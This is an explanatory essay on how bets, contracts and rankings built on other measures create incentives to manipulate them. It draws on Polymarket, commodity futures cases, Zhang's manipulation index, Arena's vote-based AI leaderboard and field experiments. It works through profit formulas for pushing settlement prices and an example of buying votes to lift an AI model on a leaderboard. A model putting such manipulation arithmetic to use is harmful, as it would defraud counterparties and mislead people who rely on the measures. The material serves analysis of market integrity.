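# Bets on prices and rankings of scores: when measures built on other measures reward manipulation

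## What are bets on prices and scores of scores?

A bet on a price pays according to the price in another market, and a score of scores ranks things by combining existing scores. Both build on an existing measurement. For example, in February 2026, Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, offered a contract that would pay if the price of another Polymarket contract stood above 5 cents for most of a particular hour. That other contract asked whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, and its price had hovered around 2.5 cents. Edelstein (2026) reported in *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* that buyers pushed the price as high as 4.7 cents once the side bet opened, although nothing had happened to make the event more likely.

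In the example, the fact is whether the event happens, the measure of that fact is a price that people read as a probability, and the contract pays according to that price. Similarly, the Consumer Price Index measures the cost of living, and a wage agreement can rise with the index. The price and the index are underlying measures, and any bet, contract, ranking or index that takes its value from an underlying measure is a derivative measure. Someone with a stake in a derivative measure can gain because the fact changes or because the underlying measure moves while the fact stays the same.

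### How a prediction market works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Columbia Law School (2026) put worldwide trading in these once small markets at under $16 billion in 2024 and almost $64 billion in 2025.

*The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) describes the mechanics with an example. One trader will pay 70 cents for a Yes share in candidate A, and another will pay 30 cents for a No share. Polymarket's software locks up their combined dollar and issues each trader a share. After the election, the holder of the correct share collects the dollar, and the other share is worthless. Either trader can sell before then. The two prices have to add up to about a dollar. If a Yes and a No together sold for $1.04, anyone could exchange a dollar for a new pair and sell it at a 4-cent profit. If the pair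 sold for 96 cents, anyone could buy it and redeem it for a dollar.

Why read 70 cents as 70%? A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects a Yes share to return 80 cents on average, so at 70 cents she buys. A trader who puts it at 60% sells. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out where this tug-of-war ends. In their simplest model, which assumes a standard form of risk aversion, a trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price p wants to hold

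x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Give each of the two traders $100. At 70 cents one wants to buy about 48 shares and the other wants to sell about 48, so the market clears, and 70% is the average of their beliefs. If the more confident trader has $300 instead, the market clears at 75 cents. The price is an average of beliefs weighted by money.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model assumes that the event affects a trader's wealth only through this one market, so everyone who buys Yes does so because she thinks it is underpriced. Someone who buys Yes to win a side bet on the price violates this assumption, but her purchases still enter the average as if they reflected her belief.

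Even without such traders, this reading of the price is approximate. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) showed that if traders are indifferent to risk, the price determines their average belief only to within an interval. Suppose each trader stakes everything she has whenever the price differs from her belief. At 33 cents, a given sum buys twice as many Yes shares as No shares, so there must be two No buyers for every Yes buyer. We can then infer from the price only that about two thirds of traders think the chance is below 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that if traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs are not too far apart, the price is typically within a percentage point of their average belief, with the widest gaps near zero and one dollar.

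Researchers can check whether the average belief is right by comparing prices with outcomes. In a well-calibrated market, contracts that trade at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, tested this on 353 million trades from Polymarket and its US-regulated rival Kalshi. Political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before the outcome had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Kalshi's weather prices tended to be too far from 50% in the last two days before the outcome, and across the whole dataset a 75-cent weather contract paid out about 69% of the time.

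Very low prices need the most care. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that purchases on Polymarket below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, although the margin of error includes zero and the loss becomes a small gain when every event counts equally. Parry (2026), in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?*, gives one reason an impossible event can trade above zero. A No share at 97 cents ties up money until the end of the year, while a US Treasury bill pays about 4% with much less risk, so few people will bother to buy No and push the price of Yes down the last few cents.

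### Derivatives, cash settlement and price impact

Finance has had second layers for much longer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025), a derivative is a contract that draws its value from an underlying asset, which neither party has to own. Southwest Airlines held derivatives that let it buy jet fuel cheaply in 2008, when energy prices reached records. Speculators take the other side of such contracts or bet on where prices will go.

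Some derivatives end with the delivery of a physical commodity. Others end with cash settlement. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, defines this in its *Futures Glossary* as one side paying the other an amount based on a price or index. If two parties agree on 1,000 bushels of wheat at $6 a bushel and the published price on the settlement day is $6.50, the seller pays the buyer $500 and no wheat changes hands. The settlement source is the price feed, website or report that supplies the $6.50. A prediction market contract resembles what the glossary calls a binary option, which pays either a fixed amount or zero. The CFTC's example pays $100 if a hurricane makes landfall in Florida by a set date.

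Cash settlement weakens the usual argument that manipulation defeats itself. Verstein (2015) recounts that argument in *Benchmark Manipulation*. A trader has to buy an enormous amount of silver to drive up its price. When she sells to take her profit, she pushes the price back down, so she has bought high and sold low. But if she also holds a large contract that pays on the published silver price, the payout can exceed her loss on the metal. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) credits this mechanism to the economists Kumar and Seppi (1992). Verstein adds that the published price normally reflects only a small share of the market. When he wrote, the leading exchange-rate benchmarks used trades from a single venue during a two-minute window.

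The size of the expense depends on price impact, which is how far the price moves for each unit bought or sold. Suppose sellers are offering 2,000 Yes shares at 3 cents, 2,000 at 4 cents and 2,000 at 5 cents. A buyer who takes all 6,000 pays $240, and the last trade happens at 5 cents. If sellers had been offering 200,000 shares at 3 cents, the same order would have cost $180 and left the price at 3 cents. Traders call the second market more liquid, meaning that people can buy and sell easily.

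Economists often summarise price impact with Kyle's lambda, the change in price per unit of net buying. In Polymarket's contracts on the 2024 US presidential election, Tsang and Yang estimated that lambda fell from about 0.518 in the early months to 0.01 by October, as trading grew. An order in the early months would therefore have moved the price about fifty times as far as the same order in October. So a market's price can become much harder to move within months, even if the rules stay the same.

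### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards have no order book, but they too turn many small actions into one number. Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public leaderboard of AI models. A user types in a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena's *FAQ* names the method that converts these votes into ratings, the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for experiments that compare things in pairs. It gives each AI model a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is

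P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the two strengths. A model of strength 3 should win 75% of its votes against a model of strength 1. The software searches for the set of strengths that makes the votes it received most probable. A vote between A and B therefore also shifts A's standing against C, even if A and C have never met, as long as other votes connect them. Arena reports the result on a scale like the one for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points conventionally means odds of ten to one.

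Neighbours on such a list can be very close. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes a sample ranking with OpenAI's o3 at 1079.39 points and a version of ChatGPT-4o at 1078.14. On the chess scale, that gap means voters would prefer o3 about 50.2% of the time, and each score has a margin of error of more than six points either way. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's raw rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given the uncertainty. The raw rank allows no ties, so a contract or press release that refers only to it can depend on a gap this small.

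### What can sit on top of a measure

One kind of second layer is a contract that settles on a market price, such as the 5-cent bet or futures on the S&P 500 share index. People move the underlying measure by trading, and they pay for it through price impact.

Contracts can also settle on a published report, count or ranking. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, lists contracts on how often Elon Musk would post during particular days in June 2026, one of them with $557,000 in volume. Buying these contracts doesn't change the number of posts. Someone who wants to change this kind of measure has to influence whoever writes the report, makes the posts or casts the votes, and the cost of doing so may have little to do with how much money is bet on the result.

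A score can also be computed from other scores, without any bet. The Dow Jones Industrial Average combines many share prices into one figure, and a composite score for AI models combines results on several benchmarks, or standard tests. If a composite gives ten tests equal weight, ten extra points on any one of them raise the composite by one point. A developer who wants a higher composite can work on whichever test score is easiest to raise. An exchange could then add another layer by listing a contract on who will lead the composite.

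### Goodhart's law with outsiders

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) gives familiar examples. Schools teach to the test, and hospitals reclassify patients to improve their reported outcomes. In these cases, the people being measured are the ones who distort the measure. They have a budget or a reputation at stake, and a supervisor knows roughly where to look for manipulation.

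When a contract is tied to a measure, anyone who can buy the contract has a reason to move the measure, including people who have no interest in what it measures and no product to promote. Some of them will want to lower it. For example, a trader who has bet on worse test results gains from them, though schools seldom do. The size of the underlying market doesn't cap the stakes, because there is no limit on the total number of contracts that people can write against an index, as Chicago Booth points out in an account of work by the economist Anthony Lee Zhang. Manipulation is profitable only if the gain on the contract exceeds the cost of moving the index. The danger is therefore greatest where a big position depends on a thinly traded index, while large, liquid indexes like the S&P 500 are poor targets.

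### Manipulation, insider trading, hedging and error

Manipulation means acting to move a measure in order to profit from the movement, whereas insider trading means profiting from secret knowledge without trying to move the measure. An insider wants the price to stay still until she has finished buying, and if her buying moves it, it moves towards the truth. Sethi, in his economics newsletter *Imperfect Information*, wrote about a Polymarket trader who placed well-timed bets on the ouster of Nicolás Maduro. If that trader had advance word, other traders had reason to feel cheated, but the bets made the price a better forecast.

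Traders can manipulate a market even when nobody is likely to have inside information. In January, *Betting on Jesus Can Save You From Insiders* (Davies, 2026) recommended betting on Christ's return because everybody could be fairly sure that nobody had inside information. A month later, traders were manipulating the price of that bet. When the bet is on a count, manipulation and insider trading can look very similar. Someone who bets on how often she will post, and then posts that often to win, is manipulating the count, while an assistant who has seen her drafts and places a bet is trading on inside information.

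Hedgers also hold positions in more than one place and may trade in large amounts. Under the CFTC's definition, a bona fide hedge reduces a risk that the business would face anyway. An airline that buys fuel contracts may well raise their price, but it would prefer not to. A hedge and a manipulation can consist of identical trades, and US regulators have to prove intent. Chicago Booth notes that a case without explicit emails or telephone calls is likely to fail.

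Honest errors happen without a motive. Traders overpay for long shots, reporters get details wrong, and two models swap places on a leaderboard because a few hundred more votes came in. These errors can also cost people money, but there is no reason to expect more of them when somebody lists a new contract on the measure.

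## When does it pay to move the measure?

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts, each paying cash equal to the closing price of a thinly traded asset. Just before the close, she buys 1,000 units of the asset. Each unit raises the price by a fifth of a cent, so the price rises by $2 and her contracts pay $2,000 more. She overpays by almost nothing on the first unit and by $2 on the last, which averages $1 per unit, or $1,000 in all. After the close, the price falls back and she sells the units at the old price, leaving her with a net gain of $1,000.

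In symbols, she holds q contracts and buys x units, and λ is the price impact of each unit. Her profit is

qλx − λx²/2

where the first term is the gain on the contracts and the second is the loss on the asset. Each further unit adds qλ to the payout, while the overpayment on that unit is λx, which grows as she buys. The two are equal at x = q. So she does best to buy exactly as many units as she holds contracts, for a profit of λq²/2. If she buys 1,500 units instead, she gains $3,000, loses $2,250 and keeps only $750.

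Profit grows with the square of the position, so with 10,000 contracts she could make $100,000. Greater price impact also helps her. It makes the asset more expensive to push, but it raises her gain in the same proportion as her loss. If the market were a hundred times as liquid, the same 1,000 contracts would earn her at most $10, and trading fees would probably use that up.

Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives an example from natural gas. A trader holds contracts on 10 million units of gas at the Houston Ship Channel. She buys 2 million units of actual gas and drives the published price from $3 to $5, so her contracts pay $20 million more. Even if she paid $5 for every unit and resold it for $3, she would lose only $4 million on the gas.

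By the simple formula, she should go much further, buying 10 million units and pushing the price to $13. But the formula assumes that λ stays constant however much she buys, and in practice sellers would bring in gas from elsewhere long before the price got that high. The formula also leaves out fees, fines and other traders, who may have good reason to trade against her.

The assumption that she resells at the old price also favors her. If her sales push the price as far below its old level as her purchases pushed it above, her loss doubles to λx². She then does best to buy 500 units, and her profit halves to $500. Kyle (2007), in *Cash Settlement, Price Manipulation, and the Modigliani-Miller Theorem*, describes a model by the economists Dutt and Harris that gives the same result for a different reason. In that model, the trader pays the final settlement price for every unit she buys, so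 her profit is λx(q − x), and pushing the price is profitable as long as she buys fewer units than she holds contracts.

Without the contracts, q is zero and only the loss remains. Pirrong (2017) surveys exceptions in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*. Someone who pushes a price up and then sells in the same market can still profit if purchases move the price more than sales do, or if her buying prompts others to buy. For example, she might push the price up to a level where she suspects many traders have left automatic buy orders, and then sell to them.

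Profit grows with the square of the position, but three things limit how large a position a manipulator can build. Buying contracts heavily just before settlement and then trading hard in the underlying market would be strong evidence of intent, as Zhang points out. The contracts also get more expensive as she buys more of them. And every contract needs a seller, who may stop selling once he guesses what she is doing.

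### Averages and thresholds

Many contracts settle on an average price over some period. If only a fraction f of her push counts towards the average, her profit becomes

fqλx − λx²/2

and she does best to buy fq units, for a profit of f²λq²/2. Say the exchange averages the price over half an hour and her push lasts five minutes, so f is 1/6. She should now buy about 167 units, and she makes about $28 instead of $1,000. If she buys 1,000 units as before, her contracts pay only $333 more and she ends up $667 poorer. The fraction enters as a square because she earns less on each unit she buys and therefore also buys fewer. She could try to hold the price up for the whole half hour, but then she would have to keep buying from everyone who wants to sell at the inflated price.

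Volume-weighted averages protect less well, because a burst of trading counts for more than its share of the time. In India, futures on single shares settled on a volume-weighted average over the last half hour. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) describes a day in September 2012 when one share rose from 69 to 88 rupees in the last ten minutes. Trades in the final three minutes averaged 14.5 rupees above the earlier price, and the settlement price was about 7 rupees above it. This puts f close to a half, even though three minutes is only a tenth of the window.

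Even so, Agarwalla and colleagues calculate that the push should have lost about twice as much on the shares as it gained on the futures. But the Indian regulator alleged that most of the trading took place among accounts linked to the same manipulator, so he was mostly paying the inflated prices to himself. When Agarwalla and colleagues wrote, the regulator had lifted its interim bans and was still investigating. If the allegation is right, averaging failed here because the loss in the formula, λx²/2, applies only when the manipulator buys from somebody else.

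Better evidence that traders respond to the settlement rule comes from the Chicago corn market. *The Effect of Settlement Rules on the Incentive to Bang the Close* (Onur and Reiffen, 2018) studies a change that the Chicago Board of Trade made in June 2012. Until then, the exchange based the daily settlement price of corn futures only on trades made on its physical floor in the last minute. About 12% of the day's floor trading took place in that minute, compared with 4.5% of electronic trading. The larger a trader's long position (one that gains when the price rises), the more likely his floor trades in that minute were to be purchases.

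After the exchange began to count electronic trades too, last-minute trading on the floor fell sharply, and the price less often swung one way at the close and back by the next morning. Some of the earlier last-minute trading was probably innocent, since anyone who needs to trade at the settlement price will trade where the exchange calculates it. But a trader who only wanted to close a long position would have been selling.

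With a yes-or-no contract, the sums change. Suppose the contract pays a fixed amount if the price ends above a threshold, and the price is currently a distance d below it. She needs d/λ units to get there, and they cost her

d²/(2λ)

With λ at $0.002 as before, closing a gap of $2 costs $1,000, a gap of 20 cents costs $10, and a gap of 2 cents costs 10 cents. If she has 1,000 contracts that pay a dollar each, she breaks even at the $2 gap and makes $990 at the 20-cent gap. When the gap is wider than $2, she does best to leave the price alone. With an ordinary contract, by contrast, at least a small push is always profitable in the model. With a threshold, she may have no incentive to move the price for weeks, then a strong one in the last few minutes of a close contest.

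Liquidity also has a different effect under a threshold contract. In a market ten times as liquid, the $2 push costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, while the prize stays the same. Thin markets are therefore dangerous under both kinds of contract, because they let her move an ordinary contract's payout further and make it cheaper to push the price across a threshold.

She will rarely know d exactly, because the price might cross the line without her or drop back after she has bought. Spending money therefore raises her chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If she spends $300 and raises that chance from 40% to 80%, her 1,000 contracts are worth $400 more on average, which is $100 more than she spent. The contract's wording also affects whether a push can work. Polymarket's side bet on the price of Christ's return required a price above 5 cents for most of an hour, so a single large purchase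 at the end would not have won it.

### How a trader who knows nothing can profit

So far we have assumed that the trader already holds her contracts. If buying them drove up their price, she would pay in advance for some or all of what she hoped to gain. *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1990; final version 1992) explains how she can avoid this.

The model has two periods. In the first, people trade futures contracts, and nobody has private information about what the asset is worth. In the second, they trade the asset itself, and the price in this market will settle the futures. Somebody now has private information. The market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, know this but can't tell which orders come from that person. When they see heavy buying, they raise the price because the buyer may have private information.

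The manipulator has no private information about the asset, but she can exploit the market makers' caution. She opens her futures position in the first period, when an order gives market makers no reason to revise their estimate of the asset's value and the price hardly moves. In the second period she trades the asset in the same direction, and the market makers adjust the price because her order might reflect news. Pirrong adds that she must choose at random whether to bet on a rise or a fall, presumably because market makers would otherwise learn to expect her. Cash settlement then closes her futures position at the distorted price, whatever its size. She would not get that price for so many contracts if she had to close them by trading with other people.

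Unlike in the simple model, the price in this model does not return to its earlier level, because the market makers have changed their view of what the asset is worth. Pirrong thinks the CFTC's case against the trading firm Optiver fits this well. According to the CFTC's 2008 complaint, Optiver agreed to buy oil and gasoline futures at whatever the day's settlement price was, then sold about the same number in the open market just before and during the settlement period. This drove the price down, so Optiver paid less than it had sold for. On other days it did the reverse. People with urgent private information have little use for a contract whose price they will learn only later, so these purchases were unlikely to alarm anyone. On most of the days, gasoline prices moved in the direction of Optiver's trading and stayed there long after it stopped.

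Kumar and Seppi also found that as the number of manipulators grows, their profits fall to zero, but their trading still affects the market's liquidity. One explanation treats their orders as noise, as Kumar and Seppi do. With more noise, a market maker learns less from any one purchase, so he has less reason to raise the price in response. This reduces both λ and the manipulators' profits. A market could therefore be full of manipulators who earn almost nothing, so low profits would be poor evidence that nobody is manipulating prices.

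Kyle thinks much of this literature misdescribes what these traders are doing. A trader who holds cash-settled contracts and does nothing on settlement day is in effect selling her whole position at the settlement price. If she buys half as many units of the asset as she has contracts, she has in effect sold half her position and kept the other half. Kyle thinks she is doing what any large market maker does when he limits his sales to get a better price. In his example, one trader is long 20 contracts and another is short 20, so the second gains when the price falls. If both replace their expiring contracts with the asset, the first buys 20 units, the second sells 20, and the price stays where it should be.

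Kyle had been an expert witness for a defendant in one such case, though that doesn't make him wrong. His example works if people on both sides are equally able to trade the asset, as professionals in a bond market may be. It works much less well if most people on one side have never traded the asset. It also doesn't fit someone who buys shares in an event she considers impossible, because she has no reason to want the shares after the side bet has paid out.

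Kyle argues that requiring traders to deliver the asset is equivalent to settling in cash, as long as anyone can place an order that is certain to go through at the settlement price. *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for contracts on the shares of companies in takeovers. A broker who has bought shares to cover a cash-settled contract has to sell them at the settlement date, which moves the price, whereas under delivery he can hand them over. Pirrong adds that sellers who may choose where to deliver can pick the place with the most ample supply, which protects them from a large buyer. Cash settlement removes that choice. Delivery is often impossible for a bet on a probability or a ranking, because there is nothing to deliver.

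### When the hedgers do the pushing

The manipulator in Kumar and Seppi's model trades only to manipulate. A later version of Zhang's paper, *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (2021), starts instead with people who want to reduce a risk.

Several oil companies, for example, might each stand to gain or lose when the oil price changes. They can write contracts only on the price in a particular auction of actual oil, not on the oil price in general, and they bid in that auction themselves. If they all bid what the oil is worth to them, the auction gives the right price and everyone can hedge perfectly. But a company whose contracts pay more when the price is high has a reason to bid a little too much, and a company with the opposite position has a reason to bid too little.

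If there are n similar companies, each contract leads its holder to bid for 1/(n − 1) extra units, which is a quarter of a unit with five companies and a hundredth with 101. The trader in the simplest model bought a whole unit for each contract because she could resell it at the old price. Zhang's companies have to keep what they buy, and each extra barrel is worth less to them than the one before. In a crowded auction, a company has to outbid many others to raise the price, and it ends up with a lot of oil it has no use for.

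The auction price is then the true price plus some noise. Zhang shows that the variance of the noise is

σ² / (n(n − 2)²κ²)

where σ² is the variance of one company's contract position and κ measures how much oil it can comfortably hold. If the companies' contract positions double in size, the variance quadruples. If their storage capacity doubles, it falls to a quarter.

An airline that buys contracts but can't bid in the auction always loses from this, because its hedge no longer follows the true price. Each oil company can move the price in its own favor, but the noise the others create also hurts it. In one of Zhang's worked examples, with five companies and very little storage, the noise costs the companies more than they earn by moving the price. Everyone would be better off if all the companies stopped, but a company that stopped alone would only give up its own gain. In another example,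 with three companies and more storage, the companies gain at the airline's expense. They also buy more contracts than they need for hedging, because they expect to move the price.

Contract markets are often far larger than the markets that settle them, so Zhang wanted a way to tell when they are too large. His manipulation index, from the 2018 version, is

C × s / V

C is the volume of contracts held by people who also trade the underlying asset, and V is the volume of trading that goes into the settlement price. The remaining input, s, is the largest trader's "capacity share", roughly the fraction of the market's ability to absorb unexpected buying or selling that belongs to that trader. The square of the index is an approximate upper limit on the fraction of the settlement price's variance that comes from manipulation. For example, if C is five times V and s is 10%, the index is 0.5,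 and manipulation accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance.

Chicago Booth reports that Zhang put the warning level at 0.7, at which manipulation could be responsible for up to about half the variance, since 0.7 squared is 0.49. He found little cause for worry in gold, cattle and Brent crude oil, but he flagged the Houston gas contract. For many delivery months, open contracts covered more than 75 million units of gas, while the published price depended on about 1.4 million units of trading a week. That ratio is above 50, so if gas traders held all the contracts, a largest share of even 2% would put the contract over the warning level.

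Size alone doesn't determine whether manipulation pays, though. By Zhang's figures, open cattle contracts for many months covered at least 25 times the weekly sales behind the cattle index. Passing the test at that ratio requires either that no trader have more than a few percent of the capacity or that most of the contracts belong to people who never trade cattle.

The index is a screening tool, and Zhang compares it to the concentration index that antitrust officials use to decide which mergers to examine more closely. Zhang's index treats every contract as if the largest trader held it, which overstates the danger. It also assumes that traders are as likely to be long as short, so it can miss a market where the biggest firms are all long or all short. It applies only to prices that come from real trades, because price impact doesn't limit people who can report a false number.

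### Measures that are not prices

Economists who work on enforcement cases have a more general scheme. Ledgerwood and Verlinda, in *Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation* (2017), divide a manipulation into a trigger, a nexus and a target. The trigger is the act that distorts something, such as a burst of buying. The nexus is what it distorts, usually a price. The target is the position that gains. (The US energy regulator uses the same scheme but confusingly calls the price the "target".) The manipulation pays if

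cost of the trigger < movement in the nexus × size of the target

This also gives them a first test for telling a hedge from a manipulation. If a company's contracts earn no more than it loses on its trades in the underlying market, they are working as a hedge. If they earn more, they may be the target of a manipulation, depending on the company's intent. The line isn't sharp, because a company that sells less than it planned will have a hedge that looks too big.

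The trigger in the inequality need not be a trade. Pirrong recounts how managers of the American Steel and Wire Company bet against its shares and then announced that they were closing its mills. The share price fell, and the managers took their profit and reopened the mills. Onur and Reiffen describe how the president of a trading firm sat on the committee that set settlement prices at a New York exchange and influenced those prices so that the firm could avoid paying what it owed on its positions. When the exchange discovered this in 2003, the firm's liability rose from $700,000 to $4.5 million, and the firm defaulted.

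In both stories the manipulator escaped most of the cost. The mills' lost production fell mainly on the shareholders, and using a committee seat has no price impact. The left side of the inequality includes only the manipulator's own expected costs, which should include the risk of punishment. A one-in-ten chance of a $20,000 fine adds $2,000 to the expected cost, enough to deter the trader who hoped to make $1,000.

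For a leaderboard, the trigger may be a batch of votes. Suppose someone holds 10,000 contracts that each pay a dollar if a certain AI model finishes first, and the model is 400 votes short. If each vote costs her 50 cents in time and trouble, she can close the gap for $200. Even if that only raises the model's chance of finishing first from 30% to 80%, her contracts are worth $5,000 more. Unlike the gas trader, who can sell her gas, she can't sell the votes afterwards, but the gain far exceeds the $200.

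The cost of moving other triggers grows differently. Pushing a price twice as far towards a threshold costs four times as much. If every vote costs the same, twice as many votes cost twice as much. An edit to a web page may cost almost nothing, but it has to survive until the contract settles. The size of a bribe depends on what the official who writes the report would accept and how much he fears prison, and he may well not know how much money is bet on the report. Heavier trading in an asset usually makes its price harder to push, but heavier betting on a count or a report need not raise the cost of manipulating it.

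One trigger can also serve several targets. In the CFTC's case against Kraft, which is on Ledgerwood and Verlinda's list, the company allegedly bought far more wheat futures than it could use. This raised the futures price, on which its swaps paid out, and lowered the price of actual wheat in Toledo, where it was buying. Training an AI model to do well on a particular test works in a similar way. The training run might cost $50,000, which would make no sense for a $10,000 bet alone. But the higher score also counts in every ranking that includes the test, and the developer can show it to customers and investors without spending more.

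## Do other traders undo the distortion?

A manipulator who overpays for Yes shares gives everyone else a chance to sell at a good price. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this makes prediction markets unusually hard to corrupt. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he answers a critic who expected coal and oil companies to distort any market on climate change. Hanson argues that such a market would become more accurate if traders knew rich companies wanted to manipulate it.

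### Manipulators as a source of profit

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, make the argument formally. They adapt Kyle's standard model of trading. As in Kumar and Seppi's model, market makers can't tell which orders come from the trader with private information. The other orders come from noise traders, who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The informed trader expects to earn

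sσ/2

where s measures how unsure the market makers are about the asset's value, and σ is the typical size of the noise traders' combined order. If σ doubles, the market makers move the price half as far in response to any given order, so the informed trader can trade twice as much. The price reflects exactly as much of her knowledge as before, and she earns twice the profit.

Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price to be close to a target and will lose money to get it there. The other traders don't know her target, but they have some idea of what to expect. If they expect her to buy 1,000 shares and she does, her purchases have no effect on the price, because the market makers have already allowed for them. If she buys only 700, she lowers the price. Only the unpredictable part of her buying affects the price, and it acts as additional noise.

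More noise gives people a reason to become informed. Suppose research on some question costs $1,000 and would earn a trader $800, so nobody does it. If a manipulator's arrival raises σ by half, the same research earns $1,200, and the market gains an informed trader.

Hanson accepts that any particular purchase can raise the price. His claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything the other traders might know.

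The argument also needs people who are able and willing to bet against the manipulator. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and can learn more by making an effort. Real traders are often cautious or short of money, so they may correct only part of an error even when they are sure of it. Some questions also leave little to research. Nobody will learn much more about whether Christ will return before 2027, so extra noise in that market can attract money but little new information.

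### Laboratory and political markets

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe the design in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*. Participants received different information about an asset's value and then traded the asset with one another. In some sessions, half of them also earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price, so they wanted a high price whatever the asset was worth. Everyone knew that these manipulators were present but not who they were. The manipulators tried to raise the price. The other participants responded by accepting trades only at lower prices than they otherwise would have, and the final prices were as accurate as in sessions without the bonus.

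In a later experiment, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that manipulators with plenty of money could destroy a laboratory market's ability to combine information when their only aim was to manipulate it, and that they misled people who were using its prices to make forecasts. So the protection depends partly on how much money the manipulators have compared with everyone else.

Optimists usually cite Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf's *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) for evidence from real markets. The paper examines betting on American elections over more than a century. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on the website TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Five minutes after the selling began, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. The price took about 45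 minutes to recover from a smaller drop that September.

Rhode and Strumpf also collected newspaper reports of election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party officials bet openly and often accused each other of rigging the odds. In presidential races, the odds usually returned to their earlier range within days of an alleged manipulation. But when they added races for governor and mayor, prices were still somewhat high five days after alleged Democratic manipulation. The median accusation came four days before the election, so a distortion that lasted five days would often have lasted until the vote. The accusations may have been wrong, however, and some of these price changes may have followed real news.

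To get around this problem, one of them made 11 planned trades in the Iowa Electronic Market, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, during the 2000 presidential campaign. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones average to choose which party to back. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the manipulation the best chance of working. The trades totaled $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in the market. On average, half of the price change disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

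Iowa had one contract on which candidate would win the most votes and another on each candidate's share of the vote. When the experimenter pushed only one, the other barely moved, so traders probably didn't think he had news. When he pushed both, the effect lasted about a day, even in the later part of the campaign, when the market had grown.

Eleven trades are too few to rule out a small lasting effect, and at least one attempt to move a price lasted longer. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in the 2012 presidential contract on Intrade, another betting site. They found that one well-funded trader had made a sustained and modestly successful attempt to manipulate the market, though its forecasts were still very accurate. That accuracy is somewhat reassuring to a reader who wants to know who will win, but much less so to someone whose contract depends on whether the price is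 49 or 51 cents at noon.

### A random push in 817 markets

The largest test so far, reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), had a less comforting result. Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets on Manifold, a site where users trade play money. At the time, users could convert their winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought Yes shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought No shares until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. They excluded markets that had fewer than 10 traders or would have cost more than $2 to move.

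The bets opened a gap of ten points between the Yes and No groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, so other traders had undone a little less than half of the push in two months. The market makers in Kyle's model, by contrast, would have allowed for random buying straight away.

Some markets recovered faster than others. Where somebody had traded during the previous day, about half of the push was gone after a week, compared with a fifth elsewhere. The reversal was 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. It was 47% for questions that also appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus and 23% for other questions, though that difference is only weakly significant. Even in the busiest quarter of markets, Rasooly and Rozzi could detect the effect of their bets a week later.

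Play money doesn't seem to explain the result. When Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 of them by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again moved back only part of the way over the six days they could observe in every market. Among markets with recent trading, the real-money ones recovered slightly less than the play-money ones, but the real-money sample is too small to conclude much from the difference.

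The price may recover only partway even if every trader is sensible. The two traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model have $100 each and put the chance of Yes at 60% and 80%, so the market clears at 70 cents. Suppose an outsider buys 20 Yes shares and keeps them. The two traders sell to her, but each sale adds to their risk, so they want a higher price. The market clears at about 72 cents and stays there until somebody's money or beliefs change. With twenty such traders instead of two, it would clear at about 70.2 cents.

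In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, 11 traders with widely different beliefs undid about 40% of a five-point push. Traders who treat the price as evidence undo less, because the push changes what they believe. If they all simply adopt the market price as their own estimate, nobody pushes it back. An outside forecast gives traders something else to rely on, which may be why the markets with a matching question on Metaculus did better.

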